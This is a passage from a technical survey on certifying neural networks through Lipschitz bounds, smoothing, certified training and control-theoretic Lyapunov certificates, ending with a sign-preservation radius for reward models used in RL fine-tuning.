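subject to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Kuang and colleagues note that this limit turns the critic's objective into a Wasserstein distance, this time with the plain distance as the cost of moving a point. If all real data sit at 0 and all generated data at 3, the answer is 3. Without the limit, the critic could multiply its scores by any number and the answer would be infinite.

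The original method, *weight clipping*, bounds each layer's spectral norm by resetting any weight outside a range such as −0.01 to 0.01. With that range, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has a spectral norm of at most 0.01 × 512 = 5.12, and the product of the norms of four such layers is at most about 690. But the bound is loose. If the weights are all ±0.01 with random signs, each norm is about 0.45 and the product is about 0.04.

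A *gradient penalty* adds a term such as (‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)² to the training loss, averaged over random points between real and generated images. This encourages a bound but does not guarantee one, because the critic may be steep between the sampled points, and even at those points the rest of the loss may outweigh the penalty.

*Spectral normalisation* divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which gives each layer a norm of 1 if that value is correct. Software usually estimates the value by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by the matrix, and any error makes the estimate too low. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of ten layers, the product of the layers' norms is about 1.1 instead of 1. A developer who needs a certificate should therefore recompute the norms accurately after training.

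Training can also guarantee a known Lipschitz bound while only encouraging that bound to meet a target. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, do this for policies that imitate an expert. They rescale each layer to a norm that training can adjust, so the product of these norms is a valid Lipschitz constant for the network at every step. They penalise the product only when it exceeds the target.

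The tighter semidefinite bounds are harder to train under because the weights and the multipliers are multiplied together. Ul Abdeen and colleagues change variables to make the constraint convex, then alternate between training the weights and solving for certified ones. The two sets of weights agree only to within a tolerance, so the trained network still needs a final check. Ul Abdeen and colleagues also split the condition into one per layer, but the best solution for each layer is its squared spectral norm, which gives the same bound as the simple product of spectral norms.

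### Layers that preserve distance

Spectral normalisation divides a whole weight matrix by its largest singular value. A matrix with singular values 4 and 1 ends up with 1 and 0.25, so a signal that passes through ten such layers along the weaker direction shrinks by a factor of about a million. The network keeps its Lipschitz bound of 1, but its output may barely change when its input does.

An *orthogonal* matrix avoids this because all its singular values are 1, so it preserves every distance. Keeping a matrix orthogonal while gradient descent changes it is difficult. One solution is the *Cayley transform*, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), which is orthogonal whenever A equals minus its transpose. In two dimensions, A has a single free number b, and the result is a rotation by 2·arctan b, so the matrix stays orthogonal whatever value training gives b.

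ReLUs cause a similar problem, since they erase changes in any unit that is off. A residual layer can avoid this by subtracting:

x − 2·A·max(0, Aᵀx) / ‖A‖².

With one input and A = 1, the layer is −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1. In general, the slope matrix is I − 2·A·D·Aᵀ/‖A‖², where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The eigenvalues of A·D·Aᵀ/‖A‖² lie between 0 and 1, so those of the slope matrix lie between −1 and 1. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, whereas the usual bound for an ordinary residual block is above 1.

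Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out in *LipNeXt* that most earlier certified networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, partly because transforms like Cayley's take so much computation. They store the orthogonal matrix itself and multiply it by a small rotation at each training step. When the step is small, they approximate this rotation with a few terms of a power series. In two dimensions, approximating a rotation of 0.03 radians by I + A + A²/2 stretches vectors by about one part in ten million, which adds up to about 0.1% over 10,000 steps. They remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data by resetting every singular value of the matrix to 1.

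They also had to replace attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so their network mixes information between positions by shifting some channels sideways, up or down.

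The largest versions have 1 to 2 billion parameters, roughly ten times as many as the VGG16 network from the verification competition. On ImageNet, the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. Each certificate needs only one evaluation and a division, so size is much less of an obstacle than it is for verifiers. A radius of 1 is still small, however, since the farthest 224 × 224 colour image from mid-grey is 194 away.

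Training settings affect how a network with a limited slope balances accuracy and robustness. If two responses are 0.5 apart, a 1-Lipschitz reward model can give them scores that differ by at most 0.5, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a preference of at most 62%. Multiplying the score gap by a *temperature* of 10 inside the loss raises this limit to 99%. A high temperature therefore lets the model fit the data with small gaps, while a low one encourages large gaps and larger certified radii. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses temperature in this way for networks that label every pixel of an image. Accuracy was highest at a high temperature, while lower temperatures gave somewhat less accuracy and more robustness.

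### Rewards learned from demonstrations

In adversarial imitation learning, a network learns to tell an expert's actions from an agent's, and its output becomes the agent's reward. This resembles a GAN, with the agent in place of the generator. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) found that agents in its setup learned nothing unless the reward's slope was limited.

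Part of the reason is that differences between situations can grow over time. Suppose the reward has constant L, each step multiplies the difference between two trajectories by at most C, and the agent discounts each later reward by a factor of 0.99. The total reward then has a constant of at most

L·(1 + 0.99·C + (0.99·C)² + …).

For C = 1 this is 100·L. For C = 1.02 the sum grows without bound, so even a reward that changes gradually between states can produce a total that changes abruptly. Blondé and colleagues call this effect *compounding variations*.

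Their method uses a gradient penalty, which encourages a bound but does not enforce one. Their theorems assume that the reward meets the slope limit, but nothing in training proves that it does. A later study of more than 500,000 trained agents also complicates the claim that explicit slope control is necessary. Blondé and colleagues report that gradient penalties and spectral normalisation were always among the study's best methods, but that general-purpose techniques such as dropout and weight decay could often match them. They reply that those techniques limit slopes indirectly. This is plausible, but it makes the effect of the slope hard to separate from other effects.

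Because the reward in this setting changes throughout training, a verifier's certificate would be valid only until the next update, whereas a limit built into the layers holds at every step.

### A similarity measure with a certified slope

Learned image-similarity measures are also losses, and small changes to an image can make them badly wrong. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo et al., 2023) attacked DreamSim, a leading measure that turns each image into a vector f(x) and defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The paper scored DreamSim by how often it matched people's judgments of which of two pictures looked closer to a third.

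LipSim is a replacement for DreamSim, trained to imitate its vectors using 1-Lipschitz layers. Let f be LipSim's network, and suppose every vector it outputs has length 1. Changing x₁ by δ then changes the distance d(x₁, x₂), up to sign, by the dot product of f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁) with f(x₂). The first vector is no longer than δ because f is 1-Lipschitz, and the second has length 1, so d changes by at most ‖δ‖.

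Dividing a vector by its length to make it exactly 1 long can greatly magnify small changes when the vector is near zero. Ghazanfari and colleagues instead move each vector to the nearest point of the unit ball, which never increases the distance between two vectors. The result has length 1 only if the original vector was at least that long, so LipSim returns no answer when it is shorter. This never happened on their test data.

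| Size of change to the image | DreamSim under attack | LipSim under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

The slope limit lowered ordinary agreement by 10.6 points and greatly improved resistance to attacks. The certified scores are far lower, at 62.9% for a radius of 0.14 and 11.2% for 0.42 in the version with 85.6% ordinary agreement. Training for larger leads raised the certified score at 0.42 to 23.5% but lowered ordinary agreement to 82.9%. The true robustness remains uncertain because of the wide gap between certified scores and scores under attack.

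The guarantee also covers only one way for a learned loss to fail, where a tiny change causes a large jump in the measured distance. An upper limit on slope cannot rule out distances that are too low, which are the errors an image compressor exploits. For example, a network that gave every image the same vector would satisfy the guarantee, but its loss would be zero for every pair.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

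Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build the limit into language models. They removed layer normalisation, divided the dot products in attention by the vector dimension d instead of its square root, and divided the GELU activation by its steepest slope. Each residual connection became a weighted average,

(1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

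where N is the number of layers. If the block has constant 1, so does the average. The bound for attention still requires a limit on the size of its inputs, which they calculate from the weight norms.

Whether a technique enforces a weight limit can depend on the optimiser. *Weight decay* multiplies each matrix by 1 − λη at every step, where η is the learning rate. The Muon optimiser produces updates whose spectral norm is at most η, so the norm w of the matrix can grow only until

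w = (1 − λη)·w + η,

which gives w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no matrix that starts below a norm of 10 can exceed it. The more common AdamW optimiser doesn't limit the norm of its updates in this way, so under AdamW weight decay only encourages small norms.

Newhouse and colleagues also developed a *spectral soft cap*, which lowers the largest singular values and barely changes the small ones. They prove that it enforces the limit under Muon. Their *spectral hammer* does not enforce the limit, because it resets only the largest singular value at each step and several may grow at once.

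On a small image classifier, the result was encouraging. A network with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary one whose bound was 7,618.8. Language models were much harder. The following networks have 145 million parameters, and accuracy means how often they predict the next token of internet text correctly:

| Limit on each weight norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
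|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary transformer) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16, with four times the training text | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The small activations suggest that the last network is far less steep than its bound allows, but Newhouse and colleagues measured them on one batch of text, which can't establish how the network behaves on other inputs. A much smaller model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, so the difficulty depends on the task as well as the architecture.

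Even a constant of 10 would certify little for a reward model. The bound measures the distance between two texts as the root-mean-square difference between their token vectors at the position where they differ most. Two unrelated token vectors of size 1 are about 1.4 apart, so replacing one word and replacing the whole response both count as a distance of about 1.4. The score could change by 14 in either case, so a lead of 2 points would not be certified against the replacement of a single word.

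### Certified training

*Certified training* puts a bound from a verifier into the training loss, so that the network learns to be accurate and easy to verify. Suppose a reward model scores response y₁ two points above y₂, and interval bounds show that small changes to the inputs move each score by at most 0.75. Then y₁'s lead is at least 0.5. The Bradley–Terry loss falls as the lead grows, so its value at 0.5, which is 0.47, is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The loss at the original inputs is 0.13. Minimising the upper bound widens the lead and narrows the intervals.

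Interval bounds take little enough computation to be calculated at every training step. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives a form that needs only two matrix multiplications per linear layer, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their widths.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that researchers got better results from training with the loosest relaxations than with tighter ones, because the loosest are smoother and more continuous. The function x − max(0, x) from the discussion of CROWN shows how a tighter bound can change abruptly. Let x range from −1 to u. A common rule sets the slope of CROWN's lower line to 0 if u is below 1 and to 1 if it is above. As u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, CROWN's upper bound drops from 0.99 to 0, while the interval upper bound only moves from 0.99 to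 1.01. During training u depends on the weights, so a tiny update can make the tighter bound jump, and the gradient does not reflect that jump.

Interval bounds are also loose only for some ways of writing a function, and training can favour the others. The two-unit example equals the largest of its four linear formulas:

r = max(0, 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2).

No formula exceeds 2 on the square, so interval bounds on a network written in this form give exactly 2, compared with 4 for the original. Training may also lower the bound from 4 to 2 by halving every score, but this also lowers the true maximum to 1. Interval training tends to lose accuracy because it restricts the network in ways the task doesn't require.

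Newer methods combine the interval bound with the result of an attack. If an attack reduces the lead to 1.5, the interval bound is 0.5, and the bound has a weight of 0.3, CC-IBP trains on a lead of 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.2. The resulting loss is not necessarily an upper bound on the worst case, so the certificate has to come from branch and bound after training.

De Palma adds a teacher network trained only against attacks, and trains the student to have internal features close to the teacher's while remaining easy to verify. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness on standard image benchmarks. But he describes the loss of accuracy from making networks verifiable as significant, and the best certified networks still do worse than adversarially trained ones on both ordinary and attacked images. Verifiers, however, cannot certify the adversarially trained networks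 in a reasonable time.

### Randomised smoothing of a score

Smoothing needs no access to the weights. It replaces r with its average under Gaussian noise:

g(x) = average of r(x + σ·n),

where n is a list of independent standard Gaussians, one per input, and σ sets the noise level. Suppose r always stays within a range of width B. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives the slope of g in any direction as

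(1/σ) · average of [ r(x + σ·n)·t ],

where t is the component of n in that direction. Because t averages to zero, we can subtract the midpoint of the range from r without changing the result. What remains of r is at most B/2 in size, and the average size of t is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Therefore

slope of g ≤ (B/2)·0.80/σ ≈ 0.4·B/σ.

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, because only one component of the noise matters. It cannot be improved in general, because a function that jumps by B across a flat boundary reaches this slope exactly.

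The sigmoid is useful here because it guarantees B = 1 for any network, including those with kinks or attention, and smoothing then turns the bounded range into a bounded slope. However, B has to be known in advance. In the two-unit example, the range on the square runs from 0 to 2, so knowing B would mean already knowing the maximum.

For scores near the bottom of the range, a better formula exists. With Φ the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian and scores between 0 and 1,

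g(x + δ) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(g(x)) + ‖δ‖/σ ).

The worst possible r gives 1 to the noisy inputs farthest in the direction of δ and 0 to the rest. If g(x) = 0.01 and ‖δ‖ = σ, this formula limits the new score to 0.09, while the slope bound limits it to 0.41.

Smoothing works well against isolated errors. With σ = 0.5, it reduces the 100-input spike from a height of 40 to at most about 10⁻¹⁵, because the noise almost always moves at least one coordinate out of the spike. A set of good answers that occupied an equally small region would disappear in the same way.

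For a large network, g can only be estimated. With 10,000 noisy copies of an input, the estimate is at most 0.019·B too low with 99.9% confidence, and halving this error takes four times as many copies. A training run would therefore need thousands of evaluations for every reward. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite this computation as a reason to prefer Lipschitz layers for similarity measures. They add that earlier smoothing certificates for such measures were very loose, partly because learned distances satisfy the triangle inequality only approximately. The certificate also covers only g, so it does not protect a policy trained on the original r.

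High-dimensional inputs bring back the difficulty that the slope formula avoided. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates has a typical length of σ√d. For an MNIST image and σ = 0.5, that is 14, which is also the greatest possible distance between an image and uniform mid-grey. Some functions can tolerate this much noise, such as an average over all pixels, where the noise largely cancels. But a network that relies on fine detail may be left with almost no usable information, even after training on noisy images.

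The problem is worse for text. In the earlier attention example, token vectors have 4,096 coordinates and a length of 64. Replacing one token with an unrelated one moves its vector by about 90. The slope bound limits the resulting change in score to less than the full range B only if σ exceeds 0.4 × 90 = 36. The noise added to each token would then have a length of about 2,300, 36 times that of the token vector, and the smoothed score would be nearly the same for every response.

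### Medians instead of averages

A few enormous scores can dominate an average. If 1% of the noisy copies score 1,000, they add 10 points to g. *Median smoothing*, a variant for regression, instead uses the median score of the noisy copies, which such outliers barely affect. It also doesn't require knowing the range B.

The guarantee uses percentiles of the scores at x to bound the median score at x + δ. Let q be the score that a fraction Φ(‖δ‖/σ) of the noisy copies of x stay below. Shifting the input by δ can reduce that fraction to one half at worst, so the median at x + δ is at most q. The same argument gives a lower bound, so for a shift of length σ, the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the scores at x.

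Covering larger shifts requires more extreme percentiles, which take more samples to estimate. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, even the highest score in the sample covers shifts of only about 3.2σ. Covering a shift of 5σ would take 24 million copies. With 10,000 copies, σ would have to be about 28 to cover the replacement of one token, so median smoothing would also add enough noise to obscure the text.

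## Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions in control

Control engineers already certify learned scalar functions over whole regions of inputs. They want to show that a controller, such as a policy that balances a pendulum, brings a system safely to its target from every permitted starting point. Simulations can test only finitely many starting points. To cover them all, engineers use a function V that assigns a number to every state of the system, and prove that V changes in the right direction at every step. If V is a trained network, the proof requires a worst-case bound on a quantity computed from that network.

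### Three kinds of certificate

A *Lyapunov function* is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. Take a system whose state is a single number x and whose next state is 0.5x, and let V(x) = |x|. Each step lowers V by 0.5|x|, which is positive except at the target, x = 0, so every trajectory approaches the target. In general, V(next state) − V(x) must stay below zero throughout the region. This difference is a scalar function built from networks, so checking the condition means bounding its maximum.

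A *barrier function* separates safe states from unsafe ones. Its value is below a threshold at every starting state and above it at every unsafe state, and no step of the system can raise it from below the threshold to above. The value can rise and fall while staying below the threshold, so a barrier function proves that the system stays safe but not that it reaches a target.

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, use a function that does both jobs. It must satisfy three conditions:

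- V is at most β at every starting state.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state, where α is greater than β.
- From any state outside the goal region where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

The system can't enter an unsafe state before it reaches the goal, because that would require V to rise. If V is never below some number c, it can't fall forever, so the system reaches the goal within (β − c)/ε steps. In the one-dimensional example, the system starts with |x| ≤ 1, states with |x| ≥ 1.5 are unsafe, and the goal is |x| < 0.1. Outside the goal, V falls by at least 0.05 per step, which guarantees arrival within 20 steps, though the slowest start takes only four.

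Random systems need a *supermartingale*, a quantity V whose average next value is never higher than its current value. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) requires V to be positive everywhere, at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states. V must also fall on average at every step until the system reaches the goal or V reaches the unsafe level. For ρ = 99%, that level is 100. If V reached 100 with probability above 1%, its average would exceed 1, which is impossible because the average starts at 1 or less and never rises. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 99%.

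Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, scale the function so that it is at least 1 in the bad states. Its value at any other state is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad one, so a state with V = 0.03 has at most a 3% chance of reaching one. They apply this to programs that make random choices as well as to physical systems.

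### The learn-and-check loop

Finding a suitable V by hand is difficult for complicated systems, but checking a proposed one is easier. Most of this work therefore alternates between training and verification:

1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning, then sample states from the region.
2. Train V, and usually the policy too, with a penalty wherever a sampled state violates a condition. For the decrease condition, the penalty is max(0, ε − fall in V).
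3. When the penalties reach zero, run a verifier that searches the whole region for a violation.
4. If it finds one, add that state or samples from around it to the data, and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, stop.

Suppose training on the samples 0.5, 0.75 and 1 produces V(x) = max(|x|, 0.4) for the system x′ = 0.5x. V falls by at least 0.1 at all three samples, so the penalty is zero for ε = 0.05. But at x = 0.3, the current and next values are both 0.4, so V does not fall. The verifier returns such a state, and the next round of training has to lower V near the target.

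Christiano objected that searching for failures and training them away would leave some undiscovered. This loop avoids that objection because it ends with a proof, but it may never end. In one set of docking experiments by Wang and colleagues, most settings took three to nine rounds, but the loop did not converge within 12 hours under the strictest limit on the slope of V.

### Checking every state with a finite grid

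One way to carry out step 3 is to divide the region into cells, check the centre of each, and use Lipschitz constants to cover the rest. In the example, let L be a proven Lipschitz constant for V. Within a distance h of a centre c, the current value can be lower than at c by at most L·h. The next value can be higher by at most 0.5·L·h, because the system halves all distances. V therefore falls throughout the cell if

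0.5·|c| > 1.5·L·h.

The true constant of |x| is 1, while the product of layer norms gave 2. The following numbers of cells are enough to cover all states with |x| between 0.1 and 1:

| Constant used for V | Cells of equal size | Cells of varying size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 14 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 |

Varying the size helps because V falls faster far from the target, where larger cells are sufficient.

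Badings and colleagues apply the same idea to random systems with a neural policy. For each cell, they check that

average next value from the centre < lowest V in the cell − τ·K, with K = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1).

Here τ measures the cell's size, and the three constants are for V, the system and the policy. The policy's constant appears because a change in the state also changes the action. Interval bounds give the lowest V in the cell.

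### The 2024 reach-avoid work

Badings and colleagues reduce K by measuring changes inside the network with weighted norms. Consider

10·max(0, 0.1x) + 0.1·max(0, 10x).

Its steepest slope is 2. A step in x changes the two hidden units by a total of up to 10.1 times the step, and the last layer multiplies this by up to 10, so the bound is 101. But a change in the second unit affects the output only a hundredth as much as the same change in the first. Counting the second unit's changes at a hundredth gives (0.1 + 0.1) × 10 = 2, the exact answer. This resembles the rescaling that Kuang and colleagues used, but it leaves the network's weights and activations unchanged.

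They computed these constants in 0.2 seconds. A competing search algorithm took at least 27 seconds to find a better constant for policies with two hidden layers, and 90 seconds for those with three.

The verifier starts with a million points and refines the grid only where necessary. If a condition fails at the centre of a cell, V is invalid, and the verifier returns that state to training as a counterexample. If the condition holds there but the margin is too small, the verifier splits the cell. On a system with a three-dimensional state, this needed several orders of magnitude fewer points than a uniform grid.

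Badings and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 128 units for both the policy and the certificate. A typical problem took 10 to 30 verification rounds of about 20 seconds each. Within a one-hour limit, they proved success probabilities of up to 99.995% on a simple linear system and 95% on the three-dimensional one. They did not test systems with more than three dimensions.

High probabilities are hard to prove because they require a steep V. For ρ = 99.9999%, V must rise from at most 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe states. Badings and colleagues therefore also train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. The decrease condition must then use the average of the exponential of the network's output, which gives high values more weight, but they report that the smaller rise matters more in practice. With this change, they could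 consistently prove probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

### Errors in the model of the system

A proof about the equations of a pendulum may fail for a real pendulum, because its next state differs slightly from the predicted one. Wang and colleagues require V to fall for every next state within a distance δ of the prediction. If V falls by at least ε without errors and has Lipschitz constant L, an error of size δ can raise its next value by at most L·δ. The certificate therefore tolerates any error smaller than

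δ = ε/L.

In the one-dimensional example, this limit is 0.05/1 = 0.05. It is exact, because an error of 0.05 at every step would keep a system that starts at x = 0.1 there forever.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways to increase the tolerance. One penalises the product of the layers' spectral norms, another demands an extra fall of L·δ at each sample, and the third trains on the worst errors that an attack can find. They tested them on a pendulum with two state dimensions and a spacecraft docking task with four. The certificate networks had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. The largest errors they could certify were:

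| Training method | Pendulum, main result | Pendulum, mean of 5 runs | Docking, main result | Docking, mean of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Slope penalty | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |
| Extra fall | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Attacks | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |

The paper's headline claim of an improvement of "up to 4.6 times" refers to the main pendulum result, where the slope penalty raised the bound by 460%, to 5.6 times the baseline. The improvement was smaller in the repeated runs, where the best method's average was about 1.9 times the baseline's on either task.

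The paper also claims up to 2.4 times the baseline's success rate in simulation. When an attack chose errors of up to 0.03 in the docking task, the baseline controller succeeded from 41% of starting states, while controllers trained with the slope penalty or the extra fall succeeded from all of them. Errors of this size are beyond the certified range, so no proof covers those successes. Tests with random errors would not have revealed the difference. The baseline succeeded every time with random errors of up to 0.05, but only 34% of the time with attacks of the same size.

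These certificates cover bounded errors in the next state. Wang and colleagues leave errors in the controller's observations and outputs to future work.

A system under constant disturbance may settle near its target without reaching it. Suppose the target is x = 0 and x changes continuously at the rate −x + d, where the disturbance d satisfies |d| ≤ 0.1. With V = x², the rate of change of V is at most −2x² + 0.2|x|. This bound is negative only when |x| is above 0.1, so x ends up within about 0.1 of the target. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train networks to satisfy conditions of this kind in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. The condition involves the gradient of V, so they also bound the second and third derivatives and use these bounds in a branch-and-bound search. They tested the method on six simulated systems, including a two-dimensional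 quadrotor and a robot arm, and report that the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of state dimensions.

Wei and colleagues use networks with a built-in slope limit. This limit is less restrictive than it seems, because scaling a valid V down by a positive factor makes it less steep and keeps it valid.

### Branch and bound on the whole loop

One can also verify a controller without a certificate function by bounding the states it can reach at each step. The simplest version encloses these states in a box, but the boxes get looser with each step, as interval bounds do with each layer of a neural network.

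In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine several steps of the controller and the system into one computation and propagate linear bounds through it. Where the bounds are too loose, their algorithm, CLIPPER, splits either a unit of the controller or the range of a state variable at some intermediate time. It uses boxes by default and the combined computation when the boxes fail.

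They tested it on 12 problems with 2 to 12 state dimensions and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The required property was false in four problems. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight:

| Problem | State dimensions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.5 |
| Oscillator (TORA 1) | 4 | 0.7 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 105.5 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 |

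It could not reach a result for a 12-dimensional quadrotor or a four-dimensional docking task, so the number of dimensions does not by itself determine the difficulty. On the unicycle, two earlier methods based on mixed-integer programmes took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds, but another competitor, CORA, took 13.3 seconds. The proofs by Akinwande and colleagues cover a fixed number of steps, whereas a Lyapunov function covers all future time. Their proofs also apply to a discrete-time version of each system, not to the original continuous motion.

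### What a reward model for text lacks

The certified systems have few state dimensions. The largest problem above has 12, and no tool could prove the property when it was true. By comparison, a single token vector in the earlier attention example has 4,096 coordinates. Engineers can sometimes split a large system into similar parts. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) proves that structurally equivalent parts can share one certificate, so a verifier needs to check only one part of each kind. The tokens of a response do not divide this way, because attention lets each token's effect depend on all the others.

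The networks are small too. A certificate with two inputs and three hidden layers of 128 units has about 34,000 parameters, while the Skywork reward model has 8 billion.

In control, the specification is formal. The goal and unsafe regions are ranges of positions, angles and speeds, and the conditions on V are exact inequalities. A limit on a reward model's score is just as exact, but a claim about the model's errors requires the true reward.

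Control engineers also have equations for the system and a bound on the equations' error. Text generation is even simpler to describe, since each step appends a token, but there is no equation with a known error that relates a finished response to its true reward.

Finally, developers can use any V that meets the conditions, so if a proof fails, they can retrain V, and even the policy, until one succeeds. A reward model, however, has to agree with people's preferences, and changing it to make a proof easier may also change the judgements that made it useful.

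## How far a reward model's parameters can move before its signal reverses

Every certificate so far has covered a region of inputs to a fixed network. Ono and colleagues instead fix the inputs and let the network vary. They take the responses that a policy has just produced and calculate how far the reward model's weights would have to move before training penalised a response it now rewards, or the reverse. The certified region is a ball of possible reward models around the trained one. If that ball contains a model that scores the response correctly, the trained model's signal for that response also has the correct sign.

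### Why the sign matters

In a group of K responses to one prompt, the advantage of response j is

A_j = r_j − (r_1 + … + r_K)/K.

A training step moves the policy's parameters along the gradient of the response's log-probability, multiplied by the advantage A_j. Taken alone, this step changes the log-probability by roughly the step size times A_j times the squared length of that gradient. Of these factors, only A_j can be negative, so its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. An error that halves A_j slows learning, while one that flips its sign makes a good response less likely or a bad one more likely.

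### A radius for the last layer

Most reward models have two parts. A feature extractor turns the prompt and response into a vector h, and a linear *head* returns the score w·h + b. The constant b cancels when we subtract the group's average, so

A_j = w·(h_j − h̄),

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. Changing w by δ changes the advantage by δ·(h_j − h̄). If δ has length ε, this is at most ε·‖h_j − h̄‖, and it reaches that size when δ points along h_j − h̄ or directly against it. The sign therefore survives every change to the head shorter than

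Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

This *sign-preservation radius* has the same form as the Lipschitz radius m/L for a comparison, with the advantage as the lead and the distance from the group mean as the slope. Randomised smoothing with noise on the head gives the same value. (The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes an advantage's size but never its sign, so the radius stays the same.)

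Take a head w = (1, 0.2) and three responses, whose average feature vector is (1, 1):

| Response | Features | Score | Advantage | Distance from mean | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | −1.2 | 1.41 | 0.85 |

Response 2 scores above average only because the head gives its second feature a weight of 0.2. Lowering that weight to zero brings the response's score exactly to the average, and a negative weight makes training suppress the response.

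### Using the radius in training

Ono and colleagues' training method, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with its worst value over all heads within ε of w. That value is ρ_j·A_j, with

ρ_j = 1 − ε/Δ_j.

At ε = 0.3, the weights ρ are 0.47, −0.5 and 0.65. The advantages become 0.38, −0.2 and −0.78, so the signal for response 2 reverses.

No single reward model produces all three of these values. The worst head for response 2 is (1, −0.1), while the worst for response 1 is about (0.79, 0.41), which raises the value for response 2. Ono and colleagues let the head differ between responses because a group's advantages sum to zero under any shared head, which makes their worst-case sum useless. Minimising the average reward over the ball doesn't help either, because the resulting penalty doesn't account for which responses have reliable signs.

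In practice, ε adapts to the batch. If the developer chooses a quantile of 0.4, 40% of the responses have radii below ε and get negative weights, however good the reward model is. This is hard to justify by the worst-case argument alone. At ε = 0.3 and distance 2, a response with an advantage of 0.01 would get −0.59, and one with an advantage of −0.01 would get +0.59. An unreliable sign is a reason to ignore a response, which clipping the weight at zero would do, but it isn't evidence for the opposite sign.

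### The experiments

Ono and colleagues tested the method with a stronger "gold" model in place of human judgement. They used the gold model to label pairs of responses, trained a smaller reward model on those labels, and trained a policy on the smaller model's rewards. They then used the gold model to compare the policy's answers with reference answers. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm), with policies from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families.

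There were four trained baselines. Dr.GRPO uses the plain advantage. UWO penalises disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, and BSPO keeps the policy close to what its starting model might write. AdvPO, from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), penalises uncertainty in the last layer, which it estimates from the reward model's training data. The win rates after training, in per cent, were:

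| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
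| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings and added almost no running time. In the sixth, TL;DR with Qwen 1.5B, BSPO beat it by 12 points. SignCert-PO's leads with the 3-billion-parameter policies are small enough to be noise.

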